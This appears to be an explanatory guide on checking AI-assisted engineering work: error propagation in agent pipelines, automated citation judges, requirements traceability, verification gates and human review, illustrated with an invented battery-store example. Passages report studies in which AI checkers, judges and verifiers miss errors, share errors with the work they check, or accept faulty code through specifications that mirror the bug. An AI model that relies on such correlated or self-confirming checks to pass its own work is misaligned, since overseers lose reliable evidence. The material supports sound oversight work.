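To find out when errors entered, Zhan and colleagues divided each run into thirds and looked for false claims that later errors seemed to build on. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of these source errors came in the first third. An open-source agent from Salesforce had over 40% of its errors in the last third. The agents also relied mostly on documents they had found early, even when later searches found more relevant ones. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the first notes when checking agents like Google's and OpenAI's.

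Zhan and colleagues inferred the links between errors from whether one claim implied another, so the links are less certain than the error counts. Less than 2% of planned steps were based on an earlier false claim, so the errors seem to have spread mainly from one claim to the next. The percentages are also higher than in ordinary work, because 75 of the questions were those on which two other agents had made the most errors and the other 25 had no answer.

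In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent in three open-source research systems wrote with what it had received, and found many errors that arose late in the run. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, the agent that puts the report together. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or using a note that had no source.

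The two results are compatible, because an agent can pick up a false claim in its first search and a true claim can lose its source when another agent writes the final text. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of sentences, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62%. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes, which raised citation recall by about five percentage points.

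### How far to trust an automated judge

AI judges produced nearly all of this section's figures on whether citations support claims, so it matters how often people agree with the judges. Two further studies report unusually high agreement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) covers medical claims accompanied by exact quotations from their sources, and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) covers citations in Chinese legal research.

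| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether a quotation supports a medical claim | κ = 0.81 to 0.86 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | Whether a legal source exists, matches the claim and applies | κ = 0.82 |
| Leung and colleagues, eight judges | Whether a page supports a claim | κ = 0.58 to 0.70 |
| Leung and colleagues, eight judges | Whether a page is on topic | κ = 0.32 to 0.64 |
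| Hirsch and colleagues | Which kind of error an agent made | κ = 0.62 |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Whether a page supports a statement | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Jeong | Whether a paper supports a claim | κ = 0.29 and 0.51 |

The studies used different claims and different people, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. It makes sense that agreement is high when the judge has one quotation to compare instead of a whole web page, which is another reason to store the exact passage with every citation.

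Percent agreement can be misleading. Leung and colleagues planted so many errors in their test report that sources supported only 18.4% of the claims. A judge that rejected every claim would have been right 82% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been zero. To produce the gold labels, a person reviewed the verdicts of six models. Where the six disagreed, individual models matched the person's decision on support only 43% to 67% of the time. Cheap judges did about as well as expensive ones.

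Judges with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes, with one accepting too many bad citations and another rejecting too many good ones. A team choosing a judge should look first at how many bad citations it accepts, because those stay in the document, whereas wrongly rejecting a good one only wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

A judge's reliability also depends on how the question is posed. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that judges giving a whole report a single score agreed with people less than 60% of the time. A judge that had formed a good general impression rarely looked for errors, so the researchers replaced the single score with checklists, counts of specific errors and direct comparisons.

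Adding more AI judges does not remove the need for people. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that a majority vote has no link to the truth unless someone has established the correct answers for a sample. In Jeong's study, the two AI judges agreed with each other (κ = 0.755) more than with a person, although the person was not a medical expert.

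Experts can also mislabel claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to label claims from research reports, including some whose correct labels were known but hidden from them. Working alone, the specialists labeled 60.8% of these correctly. In later rounds, when an AI verifier disagreed with a label, it submitted its evidence and an auditor decided which was right. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. A person may therefore be more accurate when settling disputes between an existing label and an AI verifier's objection than when labeling every claim alone.

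### A sampling plan for a long document

A long report can contain hundreds of claims that need a source, and checking every one by hand takes days. A random sample of all of them would consist mostly of background statements that nobody uses. It is better to check more of the claims that other work depends on:

1. List every claim that needs a source, including those without one. A list of citations alone cannot give recall.
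2. Use the assumption register and a forward query to find what depends on each claim, and sort the claims into groups.
3. Have a program check all the links and compare the title of each source with the one in the text.
4. Check by hand whether the sources support all claims in the top group, half of those in the middle group and a tenth of the rest. Choose the samples at random.
5. Test reliance for the few figures that decide an order or a safety limit, by changing the source and running the system again.

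The table shows invented results for a report with 400 such claims.

| What depends on the claim | Claims | Checked | Unsupported | Estimated unsupported in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order, a safety limit or a decision | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Another calculation or document | 80 | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| Nothing so far | 300 | 30 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 90 | 18 | 105 |

An estimated 105 of the 400 claims (26%) lack support, so citation recall is about 74%. Dividing the 18 unsupported claims by the 90 checked would give 20%, which is too low because the sample contains relatively few background claims.

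To weight the claims by how much depends on them, suppose that ten artifacts depend on each claim in the top group, two on each in the middle group and none on the rest. Counting an artifact once for each claim it uses, there are 20 × 10 + 80 × 2 = 360 dependent artifacts, of which 3 × 10 + 12 × 2 = 54, or 15%, depend on an unsupported claim. This figure is more useful than the 26% for deciding whether design work can continue, although any one of the three unsupported claims in the top group may be reason enough to stop.

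Nine of the 30 background claims sampled lacked support, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The team can accept that uncertainty because nothing depends on these claims yet. But it should check the 40 unchecked claims in the middle group, since about six more of them probably lack support. At ten minutes per claim, this raises the total from 15 hours to about 22, compared with 67 for the whole report.

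An automated judge can check the remaining background claims if people also check some of the ones it accepts. If the judge accepts 220 claims and a person finds three unsupported ones in a random sample of 30, then about 22 of the 220 are probably unsupported. If an engineer later wants to use a background claim in a calculation, the claim moves up a group and someone opens its source before the calculation starts.

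## Linking requirements to their sources, designs and tests

A well-supported claim can still cause trouble if nobody knows which parts of a project depend on it, or if nobody tests the design against it. Engineers track these dependencies and tests with trace links, which are recorded relations between a requirement and its source, a design element, code or a test. A table of trace links shows a missing test as an empty cell, whereas a provenance graph has no entry for it because the graph covers only work that took place.

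### Tracing backward and forward

Tracing backward from a requirement leads to the reason it exists, usually a higher-level requirement or a line in the customer's brief. Tracing forward leads to the design that meets it, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. This table covers three of the battery store's requirements:

| Requirement | Comes from | Design | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
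| R1. Cells stay below 55 °C at full output | Brief, line 4 | Heat calculation, cooler | Not needed | Cooling test |
| R2. Outside air never exceeds 40 °C | | Heat calculation, cooler | Not needed | Cooling test |
| R3. An alarm sounds when the outside air reaches 45 °C | R2 | Alarm threshold | Alarm program | Alarm test |

R2 has an empty cell because the brief gives no maximum air temperature. Anyone who filled in this table before the heat calculation would have had to ask where the 40 °C came from.

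A hurried engineer could easily have filled the empty cell, though, by copying the citation beside the figure in the AI assistant's draft. The team should therefore accept only a line from an approved document or a source that someone has opened and checked. A vague source can also hide the gap. If the brief said that the store must suit the local climate, R2 would seem to come from that line. But getting from "local climate" to 40 °C requires another fact, which needs its own source.

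NASA's software traceability rule, *SWE-052*, comes with guidance that treats an empty test cell as a problem to fix. The guidance also recommends putting one person in charge of the table and considering whether to include each requirement's text beside its number. Small projects may save effort by tracing only their most important requirements in full. That would be risky for the battery store, because R2 looks like background information and could easily get a low priority.

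### How a change makes links suspect

A link between two items can become wrong when one of them changes. Many requirements-management programs therefore mark a link as suspect if either item has changed since a person last checked the link. Someone then compares the two items, updates the dependent one if necessary and clears the mark.

Suppose the cooling engineer corrects R2 to 47 °C:

1. The program marks R2's links to the heat calculation, the cooler, the cooling test and R3.
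2. The engineer repeats the heat calculation and gets 1.875 kW per degree, and the buyer changes the order.
3. The test engineer sets the air in the cooling test to 47 °C.
4. The controls engineer raises the alarm in R3 to 52 °C. This marks R3's own links to the alarm threshold, the alarm program and the alarm test.

In this set-up the marks spread one link at a time, so a single careless review can stop them. If the controls engineer clears the mark on R3 without changing the figure, the alarm program is never marked. Software could instead mark everything downstream at once, but people would then have to review many items that need no change.

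A changed requirement may also need new links. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability*, describe a modified requirement whose old links to code may no longer hold and whose correct new links are unknown. Suspect marks cover only the old links, so they don't flag parts of the program that only the new version of the requirement affects.

Suspect marks also don't catch a statement that was wrong from the start. In the original battery store, nobody changed the 40 °C figure, so its links never became suspect. Correcting a spelling mistake can mark as many links as correcting a temperature, so people may start to ignore the marks, as they ignore "unverified" labels that appear everywhere.

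### What the standards require

Developers of safety-critical systems often have no choice about keeping trace links. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, lists guidelines that demand them for aircraft, spacecraft, cars, railways and medical devices. The details differ:

| Rule | Applies to | Links it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | From system requirements through software requirements to code, and from requirements through test cases and procedures to results |
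| ISO 26262 | Safety-related electronics in road vehicles | From each safety requirement to its source one level up, to the lower-level requirement or design that realises it, and to its verification |
| *SWE-052* | NASA software in classes A to C | From higher-level requirements through software requirements and design to code, and from software requirements to hazards, verifications and non-conformances |

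The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. Level A software has the strictest objectives and level E has none. DO-178C replaced a 1992 edition, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists traceability and the handling of derived requirements among the topics that changed. European rules are based on the same document, and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, matches the American guidance as far as practicable.

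In the battery store, a NASA-style link from R2 to the hazard "cells overheat" would have shown every reader that this ordinary line about the weather matters for safety.

### Derived requirements and AI-made assumptions

A requirement can be valid without a higher-level source. For example, when designers split a program into parts, they need rules for how the parts exchange data, even though the customer never mentioned such rules. NASA uses a similar example and tells projects to justify such requirements.

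In DO-178C, a requirement is derived if it does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement, or if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements do. Developers must explain why each derived requirement exists and pass it to the people responsible for the whole system, including those who assess the system's safety.

The rule makes sense because safety assessors start from the system they know about. Suppose the battery store's programmer makes the alarm wait ten minutes so that a brief gust of hot air does not set it off. The programmer sees this as a small improvement, but a safety assessor may know that the cells can overheat in less than ten minutes.

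New requirements can arrive late in a project. Maheve (2025), writing about aircraft systems, describes derived requirements that come out of architecture reviews and safety analyses. A single check at the start would miss them.

An AI-made assumption should go through the same process. The 40 °C figure has no source in the brief, so nobody who assessed the store's safety from the brief would have considered it. An assessor who receives R2 as a derived requirement would ask what happens if it is false, and could work out, without knowing the true temperature, that at 47 °C the cells reach 62 °C. That consequence is serious enough to justify asking for weather records before anyone orders a cooler.

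R2 is strictly an assumption, but the engineers used it as a requirement. DO-178C dates from 2011 and was not written with language models in mind, but its definition depends on where a requirement comes from, not on who wrote it.

A more serious objection is the workload, because a model can make several assumptions for every requirement and a project may have only one or two safety assessors. Outside aviation, a team can limit the rule to the assumptions in its register.

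The extra review also gives people a reason to avoid the label. A developer in a hurry can usually find a higher-level line that sounds related and link to that instead, and a model that has to complete a trace table will probably do the same. The prompt should instruct the model to leave the cell empty unless the source contains the value or everything needed to calculate it.

### Do links help the people who use them?

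*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports a controlled experiment in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks and without them for the rest. The participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on their programming skills. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

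The gain in correctness probably matters more than the time saved. If 40 of 100 solutions were right without links, a 50% gain would mean 60 were right with them, though 40 would still be wrong. The time saved may take a while to make up for the time spent on the links. Suppose a team spends five minutes on each of 600 links, or 50 hours in all. If a maintenance task normally takes four hours and links cut that by 24%, the team needs about 52 tasks to save 50 hours.

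The experiment compared having links with having none, so it did not test outdated links, which could be worse than none if people trust them and stop searching. It also measured how well people changed existing software, so it is only indirect evidence that links would expose a false requirement before anyone builds on it.

Defect counts could provide more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. A team that keeps its links complete probably also reviews and tests more carefully, so it would have fewer defects anyway. Even if projects with more complete links have fewer defects, a manager cannot conclude that adding missing links will reduce defects.

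### How often links are missing or wrong

*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined ten sets of documents that medical device manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and concluded that the trace information regulators receive is often weak. According to Rempel, all the manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, others were redundant, and some connected items at the wrong level of detail, so a reader could hardly tell why they were there.

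In *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability to relevant guidelines* (2015), Rempel, Mäder and colleagues turned safety guidelines into models of the links they require and compared these with the records of seven safety-critical systems. None fully conformed, but the standard is strict because a single missing link is enough to fail. Overlapping groups of researchers wrote both studies more than ten years ago.

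*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures from a car project. The requirements concerned trouble codes, which a car stores when something goes wrong, such as when one of its computers stops receiving an expected message. Engineers had linked 1,320 stakeholder requirements, which describe what the customer needs, to 48 more detailed system requirements. When the researchers checked all 2,132 links by hand, about 10% were invalid. They later found 429 valid links that were not in the record, so at least 18% of the valid links had been missing. The data came from a production environment, and the company's engineers already spent several weeks a year checking links and consistency.

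### Checking existing links with a model

Niu and colleagues built their tool, also called TVR, to do part of that work. For each link, it searches a collection of human-labelled pairs for the three most similar valid pairs and the three most similar invalid ones. It puts these examples into a prompt and asks a language model whether the system requirement covers the message or signal named in the stakeholder requirement.

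With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, TVR classified 98.87% of the links correctly. But a program that approved every link would have scored about 90%, because about 90% of the links were valid. Claude 2 nearly did this when given no examples, scoring 90.57% but finding only 2.45% of the invalid links. The share of invalid links a tool finds is therefore a more useful measure for someone looking for errors.

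TVR caught 93.14% of the invalid links. The paper reports 219 invalid links, but its percentages fit a total of 204. If the total is 204, TVR flagged 200 links as invalid, 190 of them correctly, and missed 14 invalid links.

The stakeholder requirements followed four wording patterns, so the collection usually contained examples very similar to the pair under test. Niu and colleagues also ran TVR without any examples of the pattern it was checking. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 97.13%, but the number of missed invalid links rose from 14 to 51. A team that starts using a new style of requirement, perhaps because a model now writes them, could lose much of the tool's benefit without seeing a clear drop in accuracy.

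### Finding missing links

Finding missing links is harder than checking existing ones, because most pairs of items are unrelated. Suppose a project has 300 requirements and 2,000 tests, which makes 600,000 possible pairs, and 600 of them are real links. Suppose also that a classifier, a program that sorts pairs into links and non-links, correctly labels 99% of the real links (its sensitivity) and 99% of the other pairs (its specificity).

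| | Real links | Unrelated pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier suggests a link | 594 | 5,994 | 6,588 |
| Classifier rejects the pair | 6 | 593,406 | 593,412 |
| Total | 600 | 599,400 | 600,000 |

precision = 594 ÷ 6,588 = 9%

About ten of every eleven suggestions are false. People would need 220 hours to review them all at two minutes each. To make half of the suggestions correct, the classifier would have to reject about 99.9% of unrelated pairs instead of 99%.

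A fast filter can help by removing obvious mismatches first. If it leaves 6,000 pairs, including 588 of the 600 real links, the same classifier would then suggest 582 real links and 54 false ones, a precision of 92%. This assumes that the classifier still rejects 99% of unrelated pairs, although the ones that pass the filter are the hardest to tell from real links. If it rejected only 90% of them, precision would be 52%. The filter loses 12 real links in either case.

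Niu and colleagues used this approach on a project with about 61,000 unlinked pairs. Three filters removed pairs whose requirements concerned different kinds of fault, pairs in which one requirement set a code and the other cleared it, and pairs with no message in common. That left 1,919 pairs, and TVR suggested links for 502 of them. People confirmed 429 of those links, or 85.5%. The other 73 were all wrong because a requirement can name one message as the condition for starting a check and another as the message to check, and the model had matched the wrong one.

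Nobody checked the 1,417 pairs that TVR rejected or the much larger number that the filters removed, so the 85.5% doesn't show how many missing links remain.

Results from other projects vary. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on aerospace requirements in which a model found 85% of the real links, but only 38% of its suggestions were right. Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the experimenters tested their prompts on the same data they had used to write them.

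Researchers in Karlsruhe added a retrieval step that discards pairs with dissimilar meanings before a language model judges the rest. They did not compare results with and without this step, so it is unclear how much it contributed. Alturayeif and colleagues reported that asking the model to reason step by step worked better than asking for a simple classification, and that open models did about as well as proprietary ones.

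Alturayeif and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of documents and report better F2 scores than earlier methods. F2 gives more weight to finding real links than to avoiding false ones. They found that both prompt wording and model choice mattered, and they still recommend that people review the suggested links. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may do better.

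Requirements are hard to link to program code because the two use different words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used language models to create extra training examples by writing new code for existing requirements and new requirements for existing code. Together with a better text encoder, these examples raised the F1 score of an established method by up to 28.59%.

A team can keep the number of suggestions manageable by searching for links only where none is recorded. If 15 of the 300 requirements have no recorded test, the classifier in the example would examine 30,000 pairs and suggest about 300 false links instead of 5,994. Most suggestions would still be wrong, because real links make up no larger a share of the pairs, but people could review them in about ten hours.

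Those reviews need care, because a false link can do more harm than a missing one. For example, a tool might link R2 to a line in the brief about operating outdoors all year. If a reviewer accepts the link, it fills the empty cell that showed the 40 °C figure was unsupported, and the table looks complete.

### When both ends of a link are wrong

A correct link shows that two items belong together, but the source can still be false or the test too weak. In the battery store's table, R2 correctly links to the cooling test, but that test uses the 40 °C figure without checking it.

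A project can have the same problem even if it follows a strict standard. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument for why software developed under DO-178C should be safe. They observed that the argument relies fundamentally on the system requirements and a separate safety process. If the system requirements contain the wrong temperature, the developers can trace every line of code to them and test all of it without correcting the error.

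Automated checks can miss conflicts between linked requirements. Niu and colleagues told the model to look only at the message or signal and ignore the rest of the requirement. This suited their purpose, because one system requirement can cover several stakeholder requirements, but the tool could still approve a link between two texts that named the same message and gave different time limits. Niu and colleagues also blame a lack of end-to-end traceability for the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost after software produced imperial units where the mission's rules called for metric ones. A link between the rule and the software would have shown engineers which two items to compare, but someone would still have had to compare the units.

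It therefore helps to record what the reviewer checked when approving a link. For a link to a source, the entry could be "opened the weather records for this site, highest reading 47 °C". For a link to a test, the reviewer can check whether the test fails when the design does not meet the requirement, by running it with a deliberately undersized cooler. At 40 °C, a cooler with 0.9 kW per degree removes only 13.5 of the 15 kW and should fail. A failure would show that the test can detect a cooler too small for the stated temperature, but the temperature still has to come from the weather records.

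## Choosing where to check and keeping checks independent

Few teams have the resources to check everything at every hand-over, even with a good register and complete trace links. Most have to decide where to put their gates, which are checks that an artifact must pass before the next stage uses it. They also have to decide whether a second gate would catch anything that the first one misses.

### False numbers in a four-stage pipeline

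In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a pipeline of four AI agents. A Researcher extracted figures from companies' financial filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short report, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Only the Researcher saw the filings. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the Researcher's output, most of them by 15% to 40%.

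GPT-4o then checked each agent's output for the errors by judging which figures seemed suspicious, without any sources. An ordinary program also checked the output by comparing the figures with reference answers and evidence from the filings.

| Output of | GPT-4o without sources | Program with reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
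| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In a separate experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash running the agents, they compared three arrangements:

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Score for internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

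Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their comparison was uneven, because the gates passed corrections to the next agent while the end check could only report false figures. The end check couldn't reduce the number of false figures, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is probably due to chance. In a real project, a reviewer who finds an error in the final report can send the report back.

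When it checked the last output, the program with reference data still found 67.1% of the errors. That rate may understate what a late check can do, because a check can't find an error that the report no longer contains. In the pipeline without checks, 39% of the false figures were gone by the end, and most of those disappeared when the Writer produced its short report. The two experiments used different models, so their results can't be combined exactly, but missing figures probably explain part of GPT-4o's fall from 72.0% to 50.9%.

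### Testing the survival formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that get past a series of gates. If s₁ is the share that escapes the first gate, s₂ the share that escapes the second, and so on, then

survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Multiplying their miss rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) gives a predicted 10.6% of errors that escape all three.

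Multiplying the rates like this is correct only if the gates' misses are unrelated, and these were related. Together, the gates flagged 76.9% of the errors and missed 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. The gate after the Researcher missed about 85 errors, and the other two gates together caught only about five of those. If the misses had been unrelated, the gate after the Analyst would have caught about 44 of them on its own.

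The paper compares its prediction with the 16.2% of false figures that remained in the final report, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. An agent can leave a figure out of the report even if no gate flagged it, and a flagged figure can stay in if the next agent ignores the correction.

It isn't surprising that the gates missed the same errors, because all three were the same program with the same reference data. If the program can't match "71200" with "$71.2 billion" at one gate, it will probably fail at the next one too. For any two checks, the correct calculation is

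missed by both = share missed by check A × share of those errors that check B also misses

Two checks that each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if their misses are unrelated, and 30% if they miss exactly the same ones.

The 10.7% for the last gate also understates how well late checking worked. That figure is a share of all 346 planted errors, but only about 85 were still present when the gate ran. If the 37 errors it flagged were all among those 85, the gate caught about 44% of them.

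### What remains of the advice to check early

The gate after the Researcher accounted for nearly all the benefit, but the experimenters had planted every error just before it, which favoured that gate. An early gate can't catch an error that enters later, and many errors in the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied arose while an agent was assembling the final report.

The detection rates are a better guide to placement. They fell most between the Researcher and the Analyst, where raw figures became calculations, and hardly changed between the Writer and the Reviewer, who only edited. The best place for a gate is therefore just before a stage that makes a statement harder to recognise. In the battery store, that stage is the heat calculation, which turns "40 °C" into "1 kW per degree".

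A check also needs something to compare the statement with. Singh and Pawar asked four other models to find the false figures in the Researcher's output without giving them sources, and the models caught between 51% and 87%. They did best on altered percentages, which often looked absurd, and worse on dollar amounts that were wrong but believable. A maximum of 40 °C is also believable, so without the site's weather records, even a better model might accept it.

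The gates' main weakness was correcting errors. Only one of their 266 interventions flagged a correct figure, but in 87 the next agent dropped the false figure without using the right one, which left a gap in the report. Whoever finds an error should correct the artifact itself, because the next agent may ignore a note. The 16.2% is a best case, because the gates had reference answers, which a real team usually lacks.

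### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

In software, the check is often a set of tests, and the same model may write both the program and the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short Python programs, and kept those with faults that were fairly hard to expose. Each model then wrote tests, either continuing the conversation that contained the faulty program or starting a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

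Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone caught 25%. The gap ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

When the researchers showed the models the code and asked them to summarise it first, reason step by step, or question their own tests, the models still did worse than when they were given only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to question them, but caught fewer faults. Giving the models both the description and the code improved results by only 1.9 points over the code alone, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code.

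Both sets of tests ran almost every line of the programs, so coverage does not explain the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that it comes from the expected results written into the tests. A model that has just been shown a program returning 7 may write a test that expects 7, even if the description calls for 8.

The programs were small and the models mostly inexpensive, and even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. The finding still supports the simple rule of writing tests before the code, or at least in a conversation that has never contained the code. The rule would not have helped with the battery store, because its test engineer took the 40 °C figure from the requirements.

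Mathematical proof can have the same weakness. A formal specification describes exactly what a program must do, so that another program, called a verifier, can try to prove that the code does it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs with their written requirements and asked for specifications, without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject the program. Of the 1,730 specifications with valid syntax, 185 (11%) led the verifier to accept a faulty program. The researchers classified 111 of these as following the program's faulty behaviour and the other 74 as too weak to expose the fault.

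The gate rejected 89% of faulty programs, but with valid specifications written in the same way, the verifier also failed to approve 69% of correct programs, often because the proof was too hard for it. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a fault. People who see many false alarms may also start adjusting the specification until the program passes. Models have trouble revising specifications too. When GPT-5.5 revised its specifications for faulty programs over several rounds, the share of correct specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. Someone other than the program's author should decide whether to change the program or the check.

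### Separate authors can make the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to have different people or models do the work separately and compare the results. Engineers have tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a voting system takes the majority answer. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs.

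Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect two or more programs to fail on the same input about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. In one case, more than one programmer checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered that the angle between them can be 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, so people make mistakes in the same places.

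Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had already limited the result to one program and said only that extra versions were less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that they were useless. The experiment started from a specification that other researchers had used before and that Knight and Leveson had rewritten to remove ambiguities. If it had contained a wrong number, all 27 programs could have agreed on the wrong answer.

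Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if both were accurate or came from the same developer. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even in a new conversation that did not say which model wrote the answer. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge tended to err in the same places.

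A stronger model's errors can be harder for a verifier to catch. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), a strong model tends to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, while weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their answers easy to reject.

Still, adding a different reviewer can help a lot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, and a team that combines several reviewers may have to read many of them.

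People seem better than AI reviewers at noticing omissions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. About 24.6% of human comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of AI comments, and the AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting. A person and a model may therefore be a better pair of reviewers than two models.

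Before paying for a second check, a team can ask what it has in common with the first:

| What both checks share | What both can miss | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The source | A climate table for the wrong town | Get the weather records from somewhere else |
| The requirements | A false number or missing condition in the requirements | Start the second check from the customer's brief |
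| The conversation | Whatever the model has already accepted | Start a new conversation without the earlier answer |
| The model or its developer | Mistakes that such models find plausible | Use another developer's model, or a person |

### How well people catch errors in AI-written work

A human reviewer is independent only if they do more than confirm that the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

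Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People without a template similarly overrated their programs in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a check. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

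People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so making reviewers spend longer would not necessarily double the number of defects they find. The share of defects they fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs did. The tasks had become more familiar by then, which may explain some of the rise, but showing reviewers what they missed takes little effort and may help.

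Doctors also have trouble catching AI errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address it properly, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

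Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of tools that write medical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. This is probably because someone checking a transcript can compare it with what was said. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft of a discharge note described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted this, and the least experienced left it in. One example is very little evidence, but it fits the pattern that reviewers do better when they have something definite to compare a draft with. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot.

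### What happens when there is too much to review

These experiments gave people only a few tasks, but AI can give a reviewer far more work than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. The number of code changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

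| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total also tripled, so roughly nine times as many changes as before went in without any human review. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors in the changes they comment on and none in the rest, human review would have caught about 16% of all errors before and 8% afterwards, even though reviewers were no less careful.

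The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. The automated reviews may have made up for some of the lost human attention. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain.

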